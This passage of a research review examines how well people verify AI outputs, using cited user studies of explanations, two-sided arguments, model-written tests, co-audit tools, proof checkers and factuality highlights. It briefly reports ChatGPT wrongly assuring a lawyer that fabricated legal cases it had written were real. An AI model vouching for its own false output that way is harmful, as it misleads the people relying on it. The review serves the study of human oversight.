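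This suggests showing a verdict when the checker is confident and only evidence when it isn't. The researchers tried a related idea, giving raters different displays at different confidence levels, but it didn't improve the combined system because the checker alone was already more accurate than assisted people on the confident cases. A chat product might still use such a rule to save its users time. But when the checker was confident and wrong, as it was about 125 times in this test set, users would see a wrong verdict and have little reason to question it.

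Quotations from the web would suit factual errors in a reasoning trace, such as the wrong Hubble launch date, better than misreadings of the question, such as the discount error. For a misreading, the equivalent display would put the relevant words of the question beside the calculation and let the user compare them. This experiment didn't test whether people would notice the mismatch.

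## Explanations for, against or on both sides of an answer

In Google DeepMind's comparison, people who saw two opposing fact-checks did no better than people who worked unaided. Other experiments with two-sided displays have had more encouraging results. Other studies look at how people use the one-sided explanations that these displays are meant to replace. In all of these studies, paid online participants judged claims or whole answers, not single steps of a reasoning trace.

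### Fact-checking with ChatGPT in 2023

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, as a fact-checking aid. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Crowdworkers had based the claims on Wikipedia articles and written them to fool other people. One true claim says that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

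The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on the same passages, and a fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The last group saw what the researchers call a contrastive explanation, which was a paragraph in which ChatGPT argued that the claim was true, shown beside another in which it argued that the claim was false.

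ChatGPT's verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table gives people's accuracy on those claims and on the rest. The two values marked "about" are weighted averages calculated from the other columns.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | All claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
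| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% |
| Explanations on both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% |

Explanations were as useful as passages overall and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many said the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

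When people overruled a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York, a contradiction that a reader can notice without outside knowledge.

With the passages added to the explanation, accuracy on ChatGPT's errors rose from 35% to 43%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the time per claim rose to 2.7 minutes.

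Showing both sides raised accuracy on those errors to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT's verdict was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If p is that share, the two displays give equal accuracy when

87p + 35(1 − p) = 73p + 56(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.60. ChatGPT was right more often than that, so people would have made more correct judgments with the single explanation. This calculation assumes that people would respond to each display in the same way if the model's accuracy changed.

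### An explanation presented as a check

In a study with a newer model, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared source documents, passages and explanations. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. According to one article, for example, feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a Scottish grouse, reduced nest losses from 53% to 22%. The researchers replaced about 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, such as a 35% rise in breeding success.

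One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an explanation by gpt-oss-20b. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer. Some of its explanations were objections to a wrong answer instead, and the researchers kept these.

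The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
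| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, but people with explanations caught far fewer errors. Their detection rate was 1.2 standard deviations below that of people with the whole article and 1.8 below that of people with passages.

People who saw passages caught the most errors but also rejected the most right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when three paragraphs weren't enough to show whether they were right. That fits their finding that the choice of display mattered mainly for lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, and much less for simple facts, such as the location of a study.

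Participants who saw the explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Seeing an apparent second opinion therefore seems to have made people trust that AI more.

The researchers excluded articles for which participants had mostly not opened the supporting material, so the results apply only to people who look at it.

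### Explanations with the evidence one click away

People who saw explanations in that experiment could not open the article to check them. In *Show me the evidence*, every participant could open two source documents inside the task window. The 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, each shown with a verdict and a certainty score from a mid-sized open model. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. The model's verdict was wrong on half of the claims.

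Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The kind of explanation did not significantly change either figure. They said they had based 68% of their decisions on the evidence, 52% on the explanation, 41% on the verdict and 31% on the certainty score. They could name more than one basis for a decision.

Explanations reduced how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more and the evidence less, though this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

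Si and colleagues' participants also had source passages beside the explanation, yet they still followed more than half of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. People may have done better here because they had only two documents to read and the explanations quoted them, which made comparison easy. They also chose between using the verdict and "do more research", whereas Si and colleagues' participants had to call each claim true or false. People declined 27% of correct verdicts, but this isn't an exact measure of under-reliance, because someone who declined a correct verdict hadn't necessarily misjudged the claim. Everyone saw a verdict and could open the evidence, so the study can't show what would happen without either.

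The explanations of uncertainty came close to arguing both sides, since they listed the parts of the evidence that agreed or conflicted with the claim. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. According to a sentence in one document, a professor had not said that a windmill will "never generate" that energy. The model first cited this sentence as evidence against the claim, then quoted a fragment of it, without the denial, as evidence that agreed with the claim. Some participants found such explanations hard to follow, and one called them "very contradictory and confused".

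### Answers that people can't verify

Participants in both studies could judge an explanation against a text, or at least against common sense. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested explanations of answers that people had little way to check. The researchers gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

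Each of the five groups had about 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four saw the answer with one addition: the model's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. DeepSeek-V3, a different model from the one that solved the problems, wrote the arguments.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
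| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

A person who accepted answers at random would have a difference of zero. The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full trace told right from wrong answers as well as those who saw the two-sided display, and the paper reports the same accuracy for both groups, 60.4%. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

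Compared with the trace, the two-sided display mainly made people more cautious. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This is an advantage where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would with a drug dose.

The fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is uncertain. Each group judged roughly 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so the fall is only about one standard error. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

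The results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. When they said they might solve it with more time, they judged 64% of answers correctly with arguments on both sides and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the solution, they judged 62% correctly with arguments on both sides and 80% with the answer alone. Perhaps an argument against a correct answer led some of them to reject it. But these subgroups are small and self-selected.

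People were poor judges of how useful the displays were. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher share than for any other display. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

### What the second side contributes

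A two-sided display could help by removing the single recommendation that people might otherwise copy, and by showing them an objection they wouldn't have thought of.

In Si and colleagues' contrastive display, ChatGPT argued each side and the interface showed no overall verdict. In the study with exam problems, participants always saw the AI's answer and had to accept or reject it. Any benefit from showing arguments on both sides there must have come from the content of the arguments rather than from withholding a verdict.

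In the fact-checking study, people gave written reasons for their decisions. In 42% of cases, they chose the side that seemed more convincing. In another 27%, both sides supported the same answer, and people adopted it. ChatGPT sometimes said a claim was true even when the researchers had asked for reasons why it was false. This helped readers because it suggested that there was no good case for the other side. Readers would lose this clue if the model could argue either side well.

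ChatGPT could be persuasive when it invented facts. For example, it wrote paragraphs supporting and refuting the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. In the supporting paragraph, it ranked him third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia", and in the refuting paragraph it ranked him fifth, which was correct. Both paragraphs gave the same number of wins, so a reader without the source had little basis for choosing between them.

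By contrast, its case against the Neptune claim was weak. It concluded that more than one spacecraft had visited, although it mentioned only one visit and proposals for future missions. It also treated 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13".

Arguments against right answers to the exam problems could be vague. One problem asked for an integral, and the AI correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer was that a solver might misuse a symmetry rule, or might get −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, which would change the answer to π²/4 + 2. It gave no evidence that the AI had made either mistake. The model that wrote the argument received only the question and the answer, not the working. By comparison, a good critic's comment on code quotes the line it objects to.

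If a critic comments only when it finds a fault, the presence of a comment is some evidence of an error. These two-sided displays include an objection to every answer, so readers can't infer anything from its presence. They have to judge what the objection says, which is hardest for the people who most need help.

### Why two-sided displays gave different results

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their different baselines. Si and colleagues' two-sided display helped mainly in comparison with a single explanation that had misled people badly, and it did not significantly beat the Wikipedia passages. Google DeepMind's participants could search the web even without assistance, so a second fact-check could add less and gave them more to read. People who saw only a claim or an exam answer had almost nothing to judge it by, so almost any relevant text could have helped them.

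The totals also depend on how often the AI was wrong. Half of the exam answers were wrong, which favours a display that makes people cautious. Given the acceptance rates above, arguments on both sides lead to more correct judgments than a one-sided argument only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time, close to the 60% for ChatGPT's explanations. With a more accurate model, the extra right answers people doubted would outnumber the extra wrong answers they caught.

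A product could avoid some of that loss by showing explanations both for and against an answer only when the model is likely to be wrong. Si and colleagues similarly suggest showing an explanation when the model is probably right and source passages when it probably isn't.

Small samples may explain some of the remaining differences. Only 16 people saw both sides in the fact-checking study, and about 25 did in the exam study, so one or two unusually careful readers could move the averages by a few points.

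Showing arguments on both sides could work less well for a reasoning trace than for a single answer. In a 100-step trace with two wrong steps, a display with arguments for and against every step would contain 98 objections to correct steps. Limiting the arguments to steps that a checker had flagged would shorten the display, but none of these studies tested either design.

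## Code execution and calculator results

When a calculator confirms a line, users don't have to weigh arguments about it, but they still need to know what the calculation covered. In the earlier discount trace, 240 × 0.85 = 204 is correct arithmetic, but the discount applies to only one of the two items.

Suppose the model shows its work as a short program that adds the two prices and multiplies the sum by 0.85. The table shows three ways to check it.

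| Check | What the computer does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing the line | Multiplies 240 by 0.85 | 204, as stated: pass |
| Test based on the question | Raises the price of the undiscounted item by 10 euros and expects the total to rise by 10 | The total rises by 8.50: fail |
| Test by the model that misread the question | Expects the total to be 85% of the two prices together | 204: pass |

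The test based on the question exposes the misreading because it checks the program against a requirement in the question. But it checks only that requirement, so a program that took 50% off the first item would also pass. The model's own test repeats the misreading and confirms the wrong total.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and all of those pass a test. If 20% of the wrong answers also pass, 92% of the answers that pass are right. If the model writes its own test and 80% of its wrong answers pass, only 74% of the answers that pass are right, so the user learns little from a pass.

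### Judging tests that a model wrote

Coding assistants often write the tests along with the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that such tests are no longer independent evidence. Users still have to check the code, and now also whether the tests capture what they wanted.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a condition doesn't hold. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short Python functions with assertions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to check the functions' output. They judged the assertions by reading them, without seeing the results of running them.

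Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about what guessing would achieve. They were about equally confident in both cases. Participants who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

One function returns the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1], but an incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it.

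Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect if it would reject at least one right output, so incorrect assertions would produce false flags. Missed errors come from assertions that test too little. Participants also rated how completely each assertion covered the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated at only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. Even people who read a test carefully may therefore have only a rough idea of what it leaves out.

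Plain-language explanations of the assertions gave no overall benefit. When an explanation omitted part of what the assertion checked, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. The researchers deliberately made about half of the assertions incorrect, so people using current models would probably see fewer incorrect assertions.

### Co-audit and spreadsheets

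People who don't read code need another way to see what a program does. Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft Research introduced the term "co-audit" for tools that help people double-check AI-generated content. Their paper, *Co-audit*, came out of a one-day workshop and offers examples and design principles but no new user experiment.

One account describes a cycle in which a person writes a prompt, receives a response and then audits it. The person may accept the response, find a mistake in it, or realise that they asked for the wrong thing. Tests based on the original request can't reveal that last problem, because a program that does exactly what the person asked will pass them.

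One of the spreadsheet tools translates code back into plain steps. In the paper's example, a user asks for average monthly sales, and the model writes Python code that divides the sales column by 12. The tool displays two editable steps, "Create column monthly\_sales\_avg" and "Column sales divided by 12". The code would run without an error even if the column already held monthly figures, but a user could spot the mistake by reading the second step. For the discount trace, the steps would be to add the prices and take 15% off the sum, which the user could compare with the question.

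Another tool, ColDeco, shows intermediate results in extra columns and groups the rows by how the program handled them. In one example, a program builds initials from people's first, middle and last names. It works for one group of rows but wrongly returns a missing value for the other. Without the grouping, a user who checked only the top of a long table might not see a failed row.

Gordon and colleagues warn against relying only on a model to audit its own output. They describe a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the cases in a legal motion it had written were real. ChatGPT said they were, the lawyer filed the motion, and a judge fined him. They also expect that some people will over-rely on co-audit tools, especially if they don't understand what the tools cover, and that others will under-rely on them if checking takes too much effort.

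*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. They started by checking what the tool had done, and moved on to whether the result made sense when something looked wrong. Ticks beside correct calculations could delay the second check by making everything look fine.

### Choosing code with runtime values on display

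Live programming displays a program's values while someone edits it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps people judge code suggested by a language model. Their Python editor, LEAP, shows five suggestions. When the user previews one, boxes beside the code show the values at each line and update after every edit.

The 17 participants were six undergraduates, nine graduate students and two professional engineers. Eight used the boxes. The other nine could run the code with a button and add print commands to see any values they wanted. Everyone could execute the code, so the experiment varied how easily people could see the values.

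All participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, with the same five suggestions:

- **Bigram:** find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there is a tie. None of the suggestions was correct.
- **Pandas:** calculate statistics from a table of dogs in three size groups, filling in missing values with the group's average. Two of the suggestions were correct. The task is named after a Python library for working with tables.

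The researchers counted a validation as successful if the person submitted a correct solution, or identified the faults in a suggestion but ran out of time while fixing them. Submitting a wrong solution without noticing the error counted as over-reliance. Running out of time before finishing the check counted as under-reliance, although a person who runs out of time hasn't necessarily rejected correct code.

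All six failed validations came from the group without the boxes. Three people over-relied on a suggestion in the Bigram task, and three under-relied in the Pandas task. The difference between the groups was not significant for either task (p = .206 for each). If three failures fell at random among these 17 people, all three would land in the same group about 21% of the time.

One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the boxes failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. The same statistical test gives a p-value of about .03 for that comparison. But the calculation was made after seeing the results and combines two different kinds of failure, so it is only a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

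The three people who over-relied in the Bigram task accepted code that handled ties wrongly. One never ran it, and the other two tested only one suggestion and didn't notice that two pairs of letters were equally common. One of those two had relied partly on a comment in the code that ties were resolved alphabetically. In the Pandas task, one person could see the output of only one suggestion because the others didn't print anything. Another printed every result but lost track of which suggestions looked promising, and the third ran out of time while printing results from small pieces of code.

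Five of the eight people with the boxes found the tie problem by noticing equal counts in the intermediate values. The other three found it by reading the code or writing their own tests. Without the boxes, only one person found the problem through intermediate values.

In the Pandas task, people who had the boxes also reported significantly less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. They spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% in the other group. In the Bigram task, neither effort nor reading time differed significantly. Completion times and confidence in the solutions did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

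LEAP shows values without a verdict, as the evidence display in Google DeepMind's experiment did with quotations. Participants still had to remember the rule about ties and compare it with the values. The display also depends on the input, so the boxes would have shown no sign of the problem if the sample text hadn't contained a tie.

### Reasoning steps written like a program

Laying out reasoning like a program can help readers find errors even if no computer checks it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of presenting solutions to grade-school maths problems. Each of 125 students used one format to judge ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error.

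In the program-like format, each step was a line of simplified code. Students could move through the lines one at a time, as in a debugger, and watch the variables change. They judged 82.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for students who read ordinary text. They also identified the faulty step in 80.1% of cases, compared with 66.1%. Both differences were statistically significant.

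The experiment tested how the reasoning was presented and did not include an independent check. Every format contained the same reasoning, including the planted error. If a line used the wrong price, the list of variables would show that price in the same way as the correct values.

The improvement with the program-like format may not come from its resemblance to code. The format also had a summary of the problem, coloured variables and the question beside the solution. The two other interactive formats, one using text and the other a diagram, shared these features, and students did about as well with them.

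Each student saw only one correct solution, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. When the researchers analysed the nine types of error separately, they found no significant difference between formats for any of them.

### Passed checks and confidence in the whole answer

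Recent studies give only indirect evidence on whether people take a passed check as approval of the whole answer. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Seven said they trusted ChatGPT, and two of them cited being able to check its suggestions with Dafny. Students in *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025) were more sceptical of passed tests, and some complained that ChatGPT's tests passed without really testing anything.

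Professionals also report that passing tests aren't enough for them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing code changes. For changes written by AI, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves gave them sufficient evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for changes written by people. They were less likely to consider test coverage sufficient when AI had written the change. The survey recorded what reviewers believe they do and did not measure whether they caught more errors.

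Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, analysed sessions in which 23 students on a linear algebra course, most of them undergraduates, used a proof checker. The students wrote their own proofs, so the study didn't involve a model's reasoning trace. LeanSide uses language models to translate each step into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and to look for a formal proof of it. It then translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics and shows it beside the student's step, with a green mark if the step passed.

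Students who doubted a proof did not immediately become more confident when LeanSide marked the whole proof as verified. Their confidence rose as they checked that each translated step matched what they had meant. One student, who had rated their confidence at 2 out of 5, was surprised when the proof passed but became more confident after going through the steps.

The translations need checking because Lean, like the Z3 solver in ReasonDiag, can check only the translated version of a step. Experts found that LeanSide had changed the meaning of 22 of the 117 incorrect steps, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. It often did this by silently fixing a small mistake that would have made the Lean statement invalid. The fixed version could then pass, leaving a green mark beside the student's wrong step.

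Students usually noticed when the translation changed a step's meaning, and agreed with the experts on 83% of those steps. In 11 revisions, they found their own mistake by seeing that the translation was different. But the researchers asked them after every check whether the translations were accurate, so people using the system alone might notice changes less often. Students also paid more attention to steps with error messages than to green ones. They missed a changed meaning in three cases, all of which led to unproductive revisions.

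A failed check did not always mean that a proof was wrong. LeanSide did not pass 15 of the 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct. It marked a step as wrong in 11 of them and marked the other four as incomplete. One cause was that the prover sometimes failed to prove a true statement. Students who were sure of a step often concluded that the system had made the mistake.

Even a correctly verified step can have a problem. Towards the end of each session, the researchers invited students to read the Lean code behind one of their steps. One student found that a step was true only because both sides of an equation reduced to zero, not for the reason the student had intended. Another found that the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to establish an earlier step, which made the argument circular. Both learned this from comments in the code, but 20 of the 23 students said that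 reading the code gave them no extra information they needed.

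## Colour-coded factuality scores

A green mark in LeanSide means that a prover has verified the translated step. In other interfaces, green means a high score, which only estimates whether the text is right. Researchers have tested such scores mostly on factual claims in chatbot answers, and those tests are the closest available evidence on how people might read coloured step scores. A process reward score can measure something other than whether the text is right, but in both cases the reader has to decide whether to check a coloured line.

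### IBM's comparison of displays

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) asked 104 IBM employees to imagine using a chatbot. They saw a question about the films Beyoncé had starred in and her co-stars, the chatbot's answer, and a Wikipedia paragraph to compare the answer with. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it swapped the years of the two films and named Foxxy Cleopatra, Beyoncé's own character, as a co-star.

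The researchers wrote the answer themselves and assigned its factuality scores by hand, from 0 (red) to 1 (green). They displayed the scores in three ways:

- **Everything coloured:** every part of the answer has a background colour
- **Doubtful parts coloured:** only parts that score below 0.5 have one
- **Numbers:** each part has its score beside it and a coloured underline

Each display came in one version that scored whole phrases and another that scored individual words. Participants saw the plain answer first and then all six versions. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted the AI system and how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain answer.

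| Display | Trust | Ease of judging accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Phrases, everything coloured | 3.31* | 4.74* |
| Phrases, doubtful parts coloured | 3.22* | 4.53 |
| Phrases, numbers | 3.21* | 4.38 |
| Words, everything coloured | 3.62* | 4.72* |
| Words, doubtful parts coloured | 3.49* | 4.88* |
| Words, numbers | 3.54* | 4.32 |

Participants ranked full colouring first for both phrases and words, and 53% preferred scores for phrases, compared with 27% for words. Do and colleagues therefore recommend colouring every phrase. The case for choosing it over the alternatives is weak, though, because no two of the six versions differed significantly in trust or ease. Colouring only the doubtful words received the highest rating for ease.

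The study can't show whether colours help people find errors. Participants saw the same answer seven times, so the first coloured version had already marked its mistakes. The researchers asked about the answer's accuracy only once, for the plain version. They also made the scores reliable and told participants that a high score meant the text was probably correct, so participants had no wrong scores to notice.

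The rise in trust is hard to interpret because trust also rose when participants found the answer harder to judge. They saw two other displays that linked the answer to the Wikipedia paragraph, one with reference numbers and one with highlighted passages. Both raised trust significantly, to 3.40 and 3.23, but participants found the answer harder to judge with them than without them (3.81 against 4.29). Some said they felt overwhelmed and distracted.

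Do and colleagues interpret the changes in participants' ratings as evidence of better-calibrated trust. The 17 people who had rated the plain answer as fairly accurate trusted the system less once they saw the scores, and the other 87 trusted it more. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate one later. It is also unclear why learning which half of an answer is wrong should increase anyone's trust in the system, unless they were rating the scores as well as the system.

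Two later studies led by Do continued this work. According to the summary in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) found that colouring answers by factuality made them easier to validate and increased trust, and *Hide or Highlight* (2025) showed that removing incorrect information can increase trust. These findings again concern ease and trust, not how many errors people caught. Hiding would also suit a finished answer better than a reasoning trace, because hiding a wrong step would remove the line that explains why the later steps went wrong.

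### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues' own experiment included misleading indicators, although they applied to whole answers and did not colour the text. Each of 5,151 US adults who regularly used generative AI saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. In the wrong physics answer, for example, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

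Some participants saw the answer alone or with icons for its sources. The rest also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer. The researchers chose the confidence level without regard to whether the answer was correct, so the indicator could not help participants judge correctness.

The simulated confidence levels still influenced people's judgments slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The same people also gave correct answers an average of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the simulated confidence level shifted their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. There was no significant evidence that people discounted high confidence more when the answer was wrong.

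Both effects are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants had no decision to make and no incentive to look closely, so the ratings may understate a label's effect on someone about to act on an answer. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by 1.4 points for wrong answers and rose by 0.5 for right ones. The type of indicator then no longer made a significant difference, but users who never learn whether an answer is correct would keep their first impression.

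Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight young chatbot users, who disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Scoring phrases separately should make people less likely to read a score as the share of the answer that is right, but they could still assume that somebody has checked a green phrase.

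### U-Lens and a limited number of checks

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested marks based on real scores. The system records signals from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as the model writes an answer, and converts them into an estimate of how likely each piece of text is to be supported. The researchers fitted this conversion on about 7,000 pieces of text that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches. The system doesn't search the web when it scores a new answer, so its marks reflect signs of uncertainty as the model writes, not a fact-check.

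U-Lens highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages, along with statements that seem to conflict. It ranks them in a side panel, and users can set a threshold to hide the less doubtful ones. Clicking an item opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. The comparison display used the same scores but only labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support.

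The 18 participants, all regular users of language models, each checked one answer with U-Lens and another with the sentence labels. They had to prepare the text for a teammate and could check only five statements, so checking a correct statement left them fewer checks for finding errors.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasted checks (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked statements judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
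| Total time (minutes) | 28.8 | 22.3 |

The differences in wasted checks and time were statistically significant, but the difference in judgments was not. These results may also come from fewer than 18 people. An average of 1.75 wasted checks per person is possible with 16 people but not with 18, because each person's count is a whole number.

U-Lens was much better at directing people to errors than at helping them recognise them. Participants using U-Lens wasted only 0.13 of their five checks on average, so about 97% of the statements they checked contained an error. Calling all of those statements wrong would have given them a score of about 97%, but they scored 72.5%. In roughly a quarter of their checks, they examined a real error and did not judge it correctly, even though they could open a Wikipedia page or ask another model.

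The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting, because U-Lens also ranked and explained the doubtful items. Nobody worked without marks, so the results don't show whether either display was better than plain text. The main results also don't show how people responded when U-Lens marked a correct statement or left an error unmarked.

### Highlights that check nothing

Highlighted Chain of Thought, the method in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), uses colours to link facts in the question to their use in the answer, not to show scores. It prompts a model to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then write a step-by-step answer with matching tags where it uses them. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can follow a number from the question into the calculation. The same model writes the answer and chooses the highlights, and nothing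 checks whether it has used the facts properly.

The researchers asked 63 students to each judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers and reasoning without them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
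| Accuracy on correct answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students who saw highlights decided about a quarter faster and accepted more answers, both correct and wrong. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. The increase in wrong answers accepted is also more certain than the increase in correct ones. If the two groups were about the same size and the published standard deviations describe differences between students, the first increase is about 2.6 standard errors and the second is less than one.

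Nguyen and colleagues note that models are right more often than wrong, and estimate that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy on real datasets. By the table's figures, this holds if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. If 95% are correct, people would judge 83% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without, but a person who accepted every answer unread would score 95%. At that level, the number of wrong answers people accept matters more than their overall accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong, and people would accept about 23 of them with highlights, compared with 14 without.

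The discount example suggests why matching colours might mislead. A model that overlooked the word "only" would probably highlight the two prices and the 15%, which all reappear in the calculation, but not the words that expose the mistake. Linking the calculation to the question can't help much if the model that misread the question also chooses which words to link.

These highlights don't indicate whether a step is right, yet they made people more willing to accept it. Some of the extra trust in IBM's study could therefore have come from the presence of colours rather than the information in them. The two kinds of colour are not equivalent, though, because these highlights only link facts, without the warning that red gives.

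Researchers could separate the effect of colouring from that of verification by showing the same traces in three versions: coloured by real scores, with those colours shuffled among the steps, and plain. Comparing the real colours with the shuffled ones would show the value of the checks, and comparing the shuffled colours with plain text would show the effect of colouring. None of these experiments made that comparison.

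### Thresholds and unmarked text

Colouring all of the text marks some of it as safe. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, high confidence made wrong answers look more accurate too, and colouring a wrong step green could do the same. Colouring only the doubtful parts avoids explicit approval. According to Warren and colleagues, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025) found that highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers.

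A threshold also hides differences between scores. In IBM's threshold display, a phrase that scored 0.51 looked the same as one that scored 0.99. If the scores were accurate probabilities, phrases scoring 0.51 would be wrong about half the time, and the reader would see no mark on them. Users may also ask for thresholds that hide a lot. When Mei and colleagues interviewed users before building U-Lens, one user suggested first showing the parts with confidence below 30% or 40%.

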